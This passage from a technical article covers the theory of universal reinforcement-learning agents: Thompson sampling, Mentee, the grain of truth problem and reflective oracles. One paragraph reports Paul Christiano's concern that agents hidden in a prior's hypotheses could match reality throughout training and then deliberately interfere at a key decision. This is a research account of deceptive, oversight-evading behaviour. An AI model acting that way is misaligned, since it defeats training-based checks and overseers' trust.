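2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, the number of steps that carries all but a small fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight.
3. Update the weights on everything that happened, and draw again.

The fraction $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks towards zero, so the blocks slowly lengthen. With a discount of 0.99 and $\varepsilon_t=0.01$, a block lasts 459 steps.

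In the two-lever example, this agent never stops trying the second lever. After the failure at step 100, the chance that it draws an environment in which that lever already pays rises towards 1 in 103. It therefore tries the lever again after about a hundred draws, and if the lever has started to pay, it finds out. Each failure makes the next attempt rarer, so the reward lost per step to these attempts falls towards zero.

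Leike et al. prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable list of environments that contains the true one. For deterministic environments, the intuition comes from sorting the hypotheses into three groups. Some have a best policy that is also nearly best in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the agent gets by acting on them, so their weight falls. The rest are too pessimistic, and acting on one may teach the agent nothing, because its predictions may be correct along the cautious path. But the true environment's weight does not vanish, so the agent keeps drawing it from time to time and then gets higher rewards than the pessimistic hypotheses predicted. In random environments a poor result may be bad luck, so the published proof instead tracks how far the hypotheses' predictions still differ along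 the agent's own path.

The punishing hypothesis in a dogmatic prior is pessimistic. In the earlier example with two buttons, it had weight 0.95 and AIXI never pressed the right button. Suppose the other 0.05 is on the true hypothesis, that the right button gives reward 1. A Thompson-sampling agent then draws the true hypothesis about once in 20 blocks, presses the button, receives the reward and discards the punishing hypothesis. At 459 steps per block, this takes about 9,000 steps on average, or about 459 million if the true hypothesis has weight one in a million. So exploration does undo the bad prior, but the average delay doubles each time the prior weight of the true hypothesis is halved. Leike and colleagues prove no rate of convergence, and think one is probably impossible for such a large class of environments.

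Thompson sampling can also be wasteful. In an example from the same paper, one slot machine always pays $1-\varepsilon$, and exactly one of $n$ others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, a Bayesian agent plays the reliable machine and loses 0.1 in total over 100 steps, compared with always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries the other machines until it finds the one that pays 1, and loses about 50.

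### Other exploring agents

Researchers have also proved guarantees for several other designs. The oldest of them, BayesExp, comes from Lattimore's 2013 thesis.

| Agent | How it explores | What happens to the gap | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis | vanishes in mean | true environment on the list |
| BayesExp | seeks information whenever it expects to learn more than a falling threshold | vanishes when averaged over time | horizon grows more slowly than time |
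| Inq | explores more often the more it expects to learn | vanishes with probability 1 | bounded horizon |
| AIQI | takes a random action in a fixed share of steps | ends up below any chosen margin | prior contains a grain of truth |

BayesExp and Inq are inquisitive only for as long as there is something to learn. Each starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and its exploration dies out. In 2016 nobody knew whether a randomised policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) answered yes with Inq, for agents whose horizon stays bounded, and left open the case of agents that look further and further ahead. (The status of Thompson sampling is a little confused. Its 2016 proof covers convergence in mean and leaves weak optimality open, although Cohen and colleagues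 list it as weakly optimal.)

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, the newest of these agents. Instead of modelling the environment, AIQI predicts the reward that will follow each possible action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it picks at random, so what it learns about its own behaviour covers every action. Its predictor has to assign positive probability to the true results of AIQI's own future behaviour, which depends on the predictor, so the grain of truth problem arises even for a single agent. Kim and Lee also use their method to prove a similar result for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions, without the strong assumptions of the earlier proof.

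### Exploration in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested small computable versions of several of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. The agents could sense only whether each neighbouring tile was a wall. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The penalty was 1 for walking over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. The agents planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures per move, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

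The AIXI approximation almost stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one, much as expected from Orseau's theorem. Thompson sampling still did worse, with low average reward and high variance. Each hypothesis it drew placed the dispenser on one tile, so the agent walked there and stayed until the block ended. If the tile was more than six steps away, it was beyond the planning horizon and the agent did nothing useful. The AIXI approximation kept moving because each tile it ruled out raised the probability of the others. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per move and a ten-step horizon, the difference narrowed, since planning in a single hypothesis takes less computation than planning in the whole mixture.

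The result is stronger evidence about short-sighted planners than about the theorem, which assumes perfect planning and concerns the limit of infinite time. It does show that a guarantee in the limit is a poor guide to performance over the first few hundred steps. The maze was also forgiving, since no tile could do the agent permanent harm.

### The price of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current situation. An agent caught in a trap where every action gives a reward of 0 does as well as any policy could from there, so it counts as optimal. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* says that its own result needs "a grain of salt" for this reason. It also proves a stronger result, that the average reward lost per step compared with the best policy from the beginning goes to zero, but only for environments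 that let the agent recover from mistakes. With geometric discounting, that condition is very demanding.

Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about strongly asymptotically optimal agents in environments where no course of action has a value approaching 1, which would mean near-perfect reward forever. For any such agent and any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with some fixed minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world always has some way to destroy itself. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

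The proof starts from the claim that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it jumped off a certain cliff only five times, although it kept getting the chance. Some computable environment matches the real one until the sixth jump and then gives maximum reward forever. That environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen, and the agent must be optimal in every computable environment, so it must jump a sixth time. The same argument applies to every later jump. If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of killing the agent, its chance of surviving 100 jumps is at most about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004 per cent.

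Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this sense, even without the assumption about near-perfect reward. AIQI is guaranteed only to get within a margin of the optimum, so the theorem does not cover it directly, but its steady random exploration has the same effect. If it explores in 1 per cent of steps and one of four actions is fatal, it has about a 92 per cent chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps.

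AIXI's tendency to stop exploring then seems less like a defect, and Cohen et al. call it reasonable. Requiring an agent to be optimal in every computable environment leads it to harm, because every reckless act is rewarded in some computable environment and the agent has to test for that. An agent without this requirement must rule out some possibilities untested, and it depends on its prior to rule out the right ones.

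### Learning from a teacher

The remaining option is to let someone else explore. Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee, which maximises expected reward under its Bayesian beliefs but sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that Mentee hands over control at a rate that falls to zero and that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, provided that its prior gives positive weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy. A dogmatic prior that meets these conditions therefore can't make Mentee do worse than its mentor forever.

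Mentee was tested in a similar maze with traps added. Each tile had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee beat Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, so it can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen.

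Teaching can help AIXI itself. Hutter proved that if a Bayesian agent takes over a history produced by another policy, and that policy explored enough, the agent acts optimally in the limit from then on. Leike restates the theorem more explicitly because readers had often misunderstood it. Kim and Lee show that AIQI does not necessarily have this ability to learn from another policy's exploration, which gives AIXI an advantage. However, it is hard to know when to stop teaching. Leike considers an agent that explores until step $t$ and then pursues reward, and notes that the right $t$ depends on the true environment, which the agent doesn't know.

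No curriculum fixed in advance can repair every prior. The dogmatic construction works for any computable policy, including "do what the teacher does for the first 10,000 steps, then press the left button forever". Those 10,000 steps of teaching don't change a prior that is dogmatic about this policy. A teacher who learns the agent's prior before choosing the lessons can aim them at its false beliefs, but otherwise the lessons may miss them.

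Wyeth has posed the open problem of when a short sequence of observations brings the universal prior of one universal Turing machine close to that of another. If such sequences usually existed, a poor choice of machine would be easy to correct. Cohen and his co-authors compare artificial agents to children, whose parents keep their surroundings safe enough that a mistake can break an arm but not a neck. They think the field may need a theory of such parenting.

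### Looking for a natural machine

Some researchers have instead tried to restrict the choice of machine. Leike mentions a proposal by Shane Legg and Joel Veness to use a symmetric prior, under which a policy that acts at random scores exactly 1/2 on the intelligence measure. One way to do this is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. This excludes some lopsided priors but not the dogmatic one. In the example with two buttons, where the left button pays 0.1, the mirror image of the punishing hypothesis predicts 0.9 from the left button and 1 forever from the right. Pressing left and receiving 0.1 rules out the mirror images, so the odds return to 19 to 1.

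In their maze experiments, Aslanides and colleagues included an agent that always acts on the simplest hypothesis not yet refuted. The hypotheses differed only in the dispenser's position, so program length could not separate them. The researchers instead treated a hypothesis as simpler the earlier its tile came in a list that began at the agent's starting corner. In mazes with a reliable dispenser, this agent clearly beat the Bayesian agent, which gave all tiles equal weight and often went deep into the maze before checking the tiles near the start. The ordering was chosen for convenience, but it acted as a prior favoring rewards near the start.

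Even with a natural machine, Paul Christiano's separate worry would remain: agents inside some of the prior's hypotheses might deliberately shape its predictions. Neither exploration nor training helps much, because these agents could make their hypotheses match the real world throughout training and interfere only at an important decision. Thompson sampling would even act on such a hypothesis alone for a whole block, with probability equal to its weight, whereas AIXI would average it with the others. Wyeth doubts that such hypotheses matter in practice, but this is a judgement about probabilities that nobody has proved.

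## Why is it hard for learning agents to predict one another?

The guarantees for AIXI, Thompson sampling and Mentee all require the true environment to be on the agent's list of hypotheses. This requirement is hard to meet when the environment contains a second learning agent, because the second agent's actions depend on what it expects the first to do.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that has a copy of the other's code. Player 1's obvious plan is to run player 2's program and show the same side. This works if player 2 just alternates heads and tails. But player 2's obvious plan is to run player 1's program and show the opposite side. If both do this, player 1 simulates player 2, who simulates player 1, and so on without end, so neither ever shows a coin. Wyeth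 and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup is poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent must expect him to think.

Game theorists usually stop the regress of players predicting one another's predictions by assuming that the players are at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. Wyeth and colleagues object that this does not explain why players who start out uncertain should learn to play any particular equilibrium.

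More computing power helps only against a weaker opponent. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given ordinary program will ever stop, would let player 1 predict any ordinary program. But if player 2 has the same oracle, it can work out what player 1 predicts and do the opposite, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in *New paper* (2016).

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

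AIXI is computationally much more powerful than any environment it considers. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, point out that even Solomonoff's predictor needs something like a halting oracle to find the next bit under every hypothesis without getting stuck on programs that run forever and print nothing. Its hypotheses have no such oracle.

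AIXI's mixture $\xi$ is on the list because it is lower semicomputable. AIXI itself, which plans with $\xi$, is not lower semicomputable, so *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that worlds containing another AIXI are not on the list. AIXI is not even limit-computable unless it is allowed to make slightly suboptimal choices.

Suppose one AIXI watches a screen that shows which of two levers a second AIXI pulls. A program that approximates this world from below can raise the probability of a percept but never lower it. After an hour of computing, the program estimates the left lever's value at 0.41 and the right lever's at 0.40, with no known bound on how far either estimate may still move. If it raises the probability of "left" to 1 and the right lever's estimate then overtakes the left's, it cannot lower that probability again. If it waits until it has established which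 value is higher, it may wait forever.

Giving the hypotheses an oracle recreates the problem at a higher level. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) describes how, for any deterministic oracle $A$, the best predictor over hypotheses that use $A$ has next-symbol probabilities that no machine with $A$ can compute. A machine with a stronger oracle, one that solves the halting problem for machines that use $A$, can compute them. But if the hypotheses may also use the stronger oracle, no machine with that oracle can compute the new best predictor's probabilities.

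When one AIXI meets another, the theorem that its predictions become accurate therefore no longer applies, though they might still be accurate.

### What Kalai and Lehrer proved

Game theorists had studied the same question for players who learn in a repeated game. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers a game repeated forever, in which each player knows its own payoffs but need not know the others'. Each player has beliefs about the others' policies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. If the beliefs are compatible with the policies that the others actually use, the players eventually predict the future of the game accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

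The accuracy here is of a strong kind, which game theorists call merging. After enough play, the player's beliefs and the truth assign almost the same probability to every statement about the future, including statements such as "he will cooperate forever". Write $\xi$ for the beliefs, $\mu$ for the truth and $h$ for the history so far. The gap between their forecasts for the next $k$ steps is the total variation distance

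$$D_k(\xi,\mu\mid h)=\frac12\sum_{h'}\left|\xi(h'\mid h)-\mu(h'\mid h)\right|$$

where the sum runs over all possible continuations $h'$ of $k$ steps. Merging means that the largest of these gaps, over all $k$, shrinks to zero as the history grows.

Accurate forecasts of the next step do not guarantee accurate forecasts of long-run play. Suppose an opponent tosses a fair coin at every step, and a player is certain that the coin lands heads with probability 0.51. For a single toss, the player's probability for any event is off by at most 0.01. For 10,000 tosses, the largest error for any event in the sequence is about 0.68, and it approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows, because a fair coin and the coin the player believes in differ in their long-run share of heads.

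David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that beliefs merge with the truth under a condition that dominance satisfies. Roughly, the argument is that the ratio $\mu(h)/\xi(h)$ is bounded and converges with probability 1. For example, if the player gives the truth a weight of 0.05, then $\xi(h)$ is never less than $0.05\,\mu(h)$, so the ratio never exceeds 20. Any disagreement between $\mu$ and $\xi$ about what happens next would change the ratio, so the disagreements must shrink to zero.

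Accurate predictions lead towards equilibrium because a player who best responds to nearly correct beliefs should be nearly best responding to the other players' actual strategies. But these predictions, like AIXI's, become accurate only along the path actually played. Kalai and Lehrer therefore conclude only that the course of play becomes nearly indistinguishable from play in some approximate equilibrium.

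### The search for a class of policies

The theorem assumes that agents have compatible beliefs but doesn't explain how they come to have them. Researchers still often make the same assumption. For instance, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the theorem to agents based on language models and assumes the grain of truth.

One might try to construct such beliefs by listing the policies that each player considers possible for the other. Player 2 computes its best response to a prior over its list. If that response isn't on player 1's list, it has to be added. This changes player 1's beliefs, so its best response may change to a policy missing from player 2's list. Adding that policy changes player 2's beliefs and perhaps its best response, and the process may never end.

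The grain of truth problem is to find a class of policies that is large enough to be interesting and contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class.

Wyeth and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the grain of truth property. Both require the class to contain a best response to each player's beliefs, but they place different requirements on those beliefs.

- The weak property requires that the truth be absolutely continuous with respect to the beliefs, so that any event the player considers impossible really has probability zero. This must hold for every combination of opponents in the class, and it covers events about the whole infinite future.
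- The strong property requires that the true environment, meaning the game together with the other players' policies, be one of the player's hypotheses, with a weight $w>0$. The ratio $\mu(h)/\xi(h)$ then never exceeds $1/w$.

A player can satisfy the weak condition without the strong one. Suppose a player is certain that its opponent tosses a fair coin at every step, but the opponent actually shows heads at the first step and tosses a fair coin from then on. The player gives the true policy zero weight, so the strong condition fails. The weak condition holds because no event is more than twice as likely as the player believes, and the player's beliefs merge with the truth after one step.

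The weak condition is also stricter than it may seem. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.51. A player who is certain that it is fair gives every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability, but gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being 0.51, which is certain to happen. A player with a uniform prior over all possible biases violates the condition for the same reason, even though its forecasts of the next toss become ever more accurate.

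The weak property is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem when the players know the game. For players who don't know it, Wyeth and colleagues use a version of the strong property.

### A small class that works

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the property with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an example that goes back to Kalai and Lehrer. Suppose a player's payoffs at each step are as follows, with a discount of 0.9 per step.

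| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 0.2 |

The class contains "grim trigger" policies, which answer any defection by defecting forever. Policy $g_t$ cooperates until step $t$ or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Policy $g_\infty$ never defects first.

For any prior over this class, a player's best response is also in the class. Once anyone has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, so cooperating would earn 0 instead of 0.2 and the player should defect forever too. Before that, the player only has to decide when to defect first. Its best response is therefore $g_t$ for some step $t$, or $g_\infty$ if it should never defect first.

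Suppose player 1 gives $g_\infty$ a probability of 1/2, and gives $g_1, g_2, g_3,\dots$ probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If it defects at once, it expects a discounted total of

$$0.75\times1+0.25\times0.2+0.9\times\frac{0.2}{1-0.9}=2.6$$

If it cooperates until the other defects, it expects about 4.09. Each step of cooperation raises the probability it gives to $g_\infty$, to 0.67 after one step and 0.8 after two, so defecting first never becomes worthwhile and its best response is $g_\infty$.

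Player 2 is suspicious and puts 0.9 on $g_5$, spreading the remaining 0.1 in the same proportions as player 1. At step 4, defecting is worth 2.80 and waiting is worth at most 2.44. Cooperating is better at earlier steps, so its best response is $g_4$, which defects just before the betrayal player 2 expects.

The two cooperate for three steps. At step 4 player 2 defects and player 1 doesn't, and from step 5 on both defect forever, which is a Nash equilibrium. Both players had a grain of truth, since player 1 had given $g_4$ a probability of 1/32 and player 2 had given $g_\infty$ a probability of 0.05. Player 1 is now certain of $g_4$, but player 2 never finds out that player 1 would have gone on cooperating. Player 1 cooperated through step 4, as $g_5$ would, so player 2's belief in $g_5$ has risen from 0.90 to 0.95. Player 2 still predicts perfectly from step 5 on, because every policy it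 considers possible now defects forever. Its discounted total is 3.67, whereas each player would have received 6 if both had kept cooperating.

Adding a single policy to the class can destroy this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates at the first step and then copies the other's last move. MIRI describes a player who is almost certain that the other always defects but thinks it might be playing tit-for-tat. Suppose the player assigns probability 0.9 to $g_1$, 0.1 to tit-for-tat and negligible weight to the rest. With the payoffs above, defecting at step 1 is worth about 2.39 and cooperating about 2.22, so the player does best to defect. If the other turns out to have cooperated, it is almost surely tit-for-tat, and the player should cooperate from step 2 on so that it copies the cooperation. No policy in the enlarged class does this, because the grim triggers never cooperate after a defection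 and tit-for-tat never defects first.

### Classes that are too small or too large

A single Nash equilibrium satisfies the definition trivially. Let each player's list contain only that player's equilibrium policy. Each policy is a best response to the others, so the lists need no further policies. But each player is then certain from the start of what the others will do, so there is nothing to learn. The players must also have settled on the same equilibrium beforehand, and the game above has several. If player 1 is certain that both will play $g_\infty$ and player 2 is certain that both will defect from the start, each sees the other make a first move to which it had given probability zero. Bayes' rule then requires a division by zero, so neither player can update.

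The opposite extreme is the class of all policies, which contains every best response but is too large for a prior to give each policy positive probability. Even the deterministic policies that ignore the other player's actions correspond to infinite sequences of "cooperate" and "defect", and there are uncountably many of these. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them, since at most two can have probability 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. If the player instead spreads its belief evenly over all sequences, it treats the opponent's actions as fair coin tosses, and after a million steps of cooperation it still expects defection next time with probability 1/2.

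Choosing a better belief does not avoid this problem. For any belief, there is an opponent that always makes the move that is less likely under that belief, so the agent's predictions never converge to the opponent's actual behavior. A program could defeat the Solomonoff prior in the same way if that prior were estimable.

The class of all computable policies lies between the extremes. It is countable, so a prior can give every member positive weight, and it contains any opponent that an ordinary program could implement. But a best response to such a prior is in general not computable, for much the same reason that AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Before 2016, researchers had found the grain of truth property only in small classes like the grim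 triggers. John Nachbar had proved, as had Dean Foster and Peyton Young, that some natural requirements on a larger class contradict one another.

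## What is a reflective oracle?

A reflective oracle lets a program find the output probabilities of any program that queries the same oracle, including itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) defined it in *Reflective Oracles*. It avoids the gap in computing power between an agent and its hypotheses, which an ordinary oracle only moves up a level.

### What a program can ask

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device attached to a computer. A program writes a question on a special tape and enters a special state, and its next step depends on the answer. The definition of an oracle specifies which answers it gives, but not how it finds them.

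No oracle can correctly return the output of every program from its description if the programs can call the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues consider such an oracle, the obvious one for predicting other programs, in their work on reflective versions of AIXI. It cannot exist even though they let it return anything for programs that run forever. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, a program can obtain its own description, so some program asks the oracle what it will output and then outputs the opposite, which makes the oracle's answer wrong.

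A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this machine output 1 on this input with probability greater than $p$?", where $p$ is a rational number between 0 and 1. It returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. The machine is a probabilistic Turing machine that may itself query the oracle. The oracle may also answer at random, with fresh randomness at each call, so two calls with the same question can return different answers. The probabilities of returning 1 for each question therefore describe the oracle completely.

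### The definition

The 2015 definition covers machines that take no input and are certain to halt with output 0 or 1. Write $\Pr(M=1)$ for the probability that machine $M$ outputs 1, and $O(M,p)$ for the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the question about $M$ and $p$. The oracle is reflective if, for every such machine and every $p$,

$$\Pr(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

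If $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 at $p=1/4$ and 0 at $p=1/2$. At $p=0.3$ it may give either answer or choose between them at random.

The probability $\Pr(M=1)$ can depend on the oracle, since $M$ may query it. The definition therefore requires the oracle's answers to be consistent with the behaviour of the machines that receive them, and it isn't obvious that such an oracle exists.

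Wyeth and colleagues give a version for any finite set of output symbols and for machines that may run forever. Let $\lambda_T^O(\alpha\mid x)$ be the probability that machine $T$, with access to oracle $O$, halts on input $x$ with the symbol $\alpha$ as its output. A question now also names a symbol, and $O_\alpha(T,x,p)$ is the probability of the answer 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every machine and input, there are numbers $q_\alpha$, one for each symbol, such that

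$$\sum_\alpha q_\alpha=1,\qquad q_\alpha\ge\lambda_T^O(\alpha\mid x)$$

$$O_\alpha(T,x,p)=1\ \text{ if } p<q_\alpha,\qquad O_\alpha(T,x,p)=0\ \text{ if } p>q_\alpha$$

At $p=q_\alpha$ the oracle may randomise. Their definition also requires $q_\alpha$ to be at most 1 minus the total probability of the other outputs, but this follows from the two conditions in the first line.

Suppose a machine chooses among "left", "right" and "wait". It outputs "left" with probability 0.5 and "right" with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 meet the conditions, and so do 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The value for "left" can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. If the machine were certain to halt with one of the three symbols, the values would have to equal its output probabilities.

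### The machine that does the opposite

Suppose a machine with two possible outputs, A and B, is designed to try to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs A with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs B if the answer is 1 and A if the answer is 0.

Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The machine always halts, so $q_A$ equals its probability of outputting A, which is $1-r$. There are three cases.

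- If $q_A>1/2$, the oracle must answer 1 every time. The machine then always outputs B, so $q_A=0$, which is a contradiction.
- If $q_A<1/2$, the oracle must answer 0 every time. The machine then always outputs A, so $q_A=1$, which is again a contradiction.
- If $q_A=1/2$, then $r=1/2$, and the definition allows this because the threshold in the question equals $q_A$.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this question with a fair coin toss. The question is about the probability that the machine outputs A, which is exactly 1/2, and the definition permits both answers at that value. So the oracle may answer yes even though the machine then outputs B. The machine can make any prediction of its next output wrong without moving the probability away from 1/2.

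The required probability of answering 1 need not be 1/2. If the machine queries the oracle with threshold 0.3, it must output A with probability 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7. A machine could instead make the original query twice and output A only if both answers are 0. It then outputs A with probability $(1-r)^2$, which must again equal 1/2, so $r=1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.29$. This calculation assumes that the oracle randomizes independently at each call. If it randomized once and reused the result, the two answers would always agree and $r$ would have to be 1/2.

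### Recovering the probabilities by binary search

Each answer shows whether $q$ is above or below $p$, so a program can find $q$ by repeatedly halving an interval. The search goes as follows for a machine with $q=0.3$.

| Threshold in the question | Answer | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
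| 0.28125 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Ten questions narrow the interval to less than a thousandth, and twenty to less than a millionth. Any program with access to the oracle can therefore estimate $q$ to any precision fixed in advance.

If the search tests the value $q$ itself, the oracle's answer can be random. Suppose $q=0.5$ and the search begins at 0.5. If the oracle answers 1, the search continues between 0.5 and 1, every later answer is 0, and the interval shrinks toward 0.5 from above. If it answers 0, the interval shrinks toward 0.5 from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also notes that the search may take a random route but its limit is always correct.

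The searching program passes a machine's description to the oracle and never runs the machine itself. This prevents the endless regress in matching pennies. Player 1 can search for the probability that player 2 shows heads while player 2 does the same for player 1. Each finishes after twenty queries, because neither has to wait for the other's program.

The same method lets a program imitate another machine's randomness exactly. The answers in the table, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, are the first binary digits of 0.3. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a program that tosses a fair coin before each question. On heads it outputs the answer to that question and stops. On tails it uses the answer to choose the next threshold and continues. It stops at the $n$th question with probability $2^{-n}$, so it outputs 1 with probability

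$$\frac14+\frac1{32}+\frac1{64}+\dots=0.3$$

It needs two questions on average, and the chance that it never stops is zero, even if the machine it imitates often runs forever.

### Sharing out the probability of never halting

A machine that may run forever yields a semimeasure, because its output probabilities can add up to less than 1. The values $q_\alpha$ add up to exactly 1, and each is at least the machine's own probability for that symbol, so they fill in the missing probability. Replacing the machine's probabilities with the $q_\alpha$ at every input gives a probability measure, which Wyeth and colleagues call the semimeasure's completion.

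For the machine that outputs "left" with probability 0.5 and "right" with 0.2, Solomonoff's rescaling would give about 0.71 and 0.29. A reflective oracle may divide the missing 0.3 in these proportions or any others, and may give all of it to "wait", which the machine never outputs. The division can also differ between two machines with identical output probabilities, because each question is about a particular machine. For a machine that never halts and never queries the oracle, any probabilities that sum to 1 are acceptable.

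The completion can't always be used to tell which programs halt. Suppose a machine runs an ordinary program and outputs 1 if that program ever stops. If the program stops, $q_1=1$ and the oracle answers 1 at the threshold 1/2. If the program runs forever, all the probability is missing and the oracle may assign it to the output 1, so it may answer 1 here too. An answer of 0 would prove that the program never stops, but some reflective oracles might never give it. Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can decide which programs halt with every reflective oracle. Their proof relies on a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. If a machine could decide halting, it could calculate that oracle's answer about itself, without any randomness, and output the opposite, which would make the answer wrong.

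The class of programs with access to the oracle is also closed under completion. One such program can estimate the completed probabilities of any machine, and another can sample from them. The oracle covers the sampling program too, and because that program always halts, its completion is its own output distribution.

### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to be consistent for all machines together, including machines that query the oracle about each other, which is harder than handling a few contradictory machines one by one. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one exists, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof to larger alphabets. The proof treats the oracle as a fixed point of a map on candidate oracles, meaning a candidate that is consistent with itself.

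A candidate consists of two infinite lists. One, called query, gives the probability of answering 1 to each question. The other, called eval, gives each machine a probability distribution over output symbols. A machine here includes the contents of its tapes, so a machine that has taken one step is a different machine on the list. The two lists need not be consistent with each other at first.

The map takes a candidate and returns the set of all new pairs of lists that agree with it. In the new query list, the answer to a question with threshold $p$ is 1 if the old eval value is above $p$, 0 if it is below, and any probability at all if the two are equal. The new eval list looks one step ahead:

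- If the machine outputs a symbol in its next step, that symbol gets probability 1.
- If the machine takes an ordinary step, it gets the old eval value of the machine it turns into.
- If the machine tosses a coin, it gets the average of the old values for the two outcomes.
- If the machine queries the oracle, it gets a weighted average of the old values for the two answers, with weights from the old query list.

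(A machine that halts with an invalid output can get any distribution.) A fixed point is a candidate that belongs to its own set, so all the rules hold between a single pair of lists. By induction, eval gives each symbol at least the probability that the machine outputs it within $n$ steps, for every $n$. The eval values can therefore serve as the $q_\alpha$ in the definition, and the query list is a reflective oracle.

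The rules also leave some freedom in completion. If a machine keeps returning to exactly the same state, the rules require only that its eval equal itself, which is true of every distribution. If a machine outputs A with probability 1/2 and otherwise enters such a loop, its eval value for A is $1/2+e/2$, where $e$ is the loop's eval value for A and can be any number from 0 to 1.

Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that maps from points to sets have fixed points under certain conditions, and Ky Fan extended the theorem in 1952 to the infinite-dimensional spaces that this proof needs. The space of candidates must be compact and convex, which holds because every entry is a probability or a distribution over finitely many symbols. The set that the map assigns to a candidate must be non-empty, closed and convex, which holds because every entry in the new lists is either fixed or free to take any possible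 value. The map must also respect limits: if a sequence of candidates and a sequence of new lists agreeing with them both converge, their limits must agree too. This could fail only at the threshold, where the required answer jumps from 1 to 0. If the limiting eval value is above $p$, the values in the sequence are eventually above $p$ as well, so the answers are eventually 1 and their limit is 1. If the limiting value is exactly $p$, every answer is allowed, so the limits agree.

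The machine that does the opposite shows why the oracle must be free to randomise. Let $r$ be the candidate probability that the oracle answers 1. The machine outputs A with probability $1-r$, so the map sends every $r$ below 1/2 to the answer 1 and every $r$ above 1/2 to the answer 0. At $r=1/2$ it returns the whole interval from 0 to 1, so 1/2 is a fixed point. If the oracle could not randomise, the set at 1/2 would contain only 0 and 1, which is not convex, and the map would have no fixed point.

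Fan's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding one. For this reason, Leike and colleagues call the 2015 proof non-constructive, and they separately construct a limit-computable reflective oracle. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a unique fixed point, and there are many different reflective oracles.

### The connection with Nash equilibrium

In 1950 John Nash used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. A candidate equilibrium gives the probability of each player's actions, and Nash's map sends it to the set of best responses. A player's best response can jump from one action to another as the others' probabilities change, and at the point of the jump every mixture of the two is equally good. This indifference makes the set of best responses convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires, and the oracle's freedom at $p=q$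 does the same for the oracle's map.

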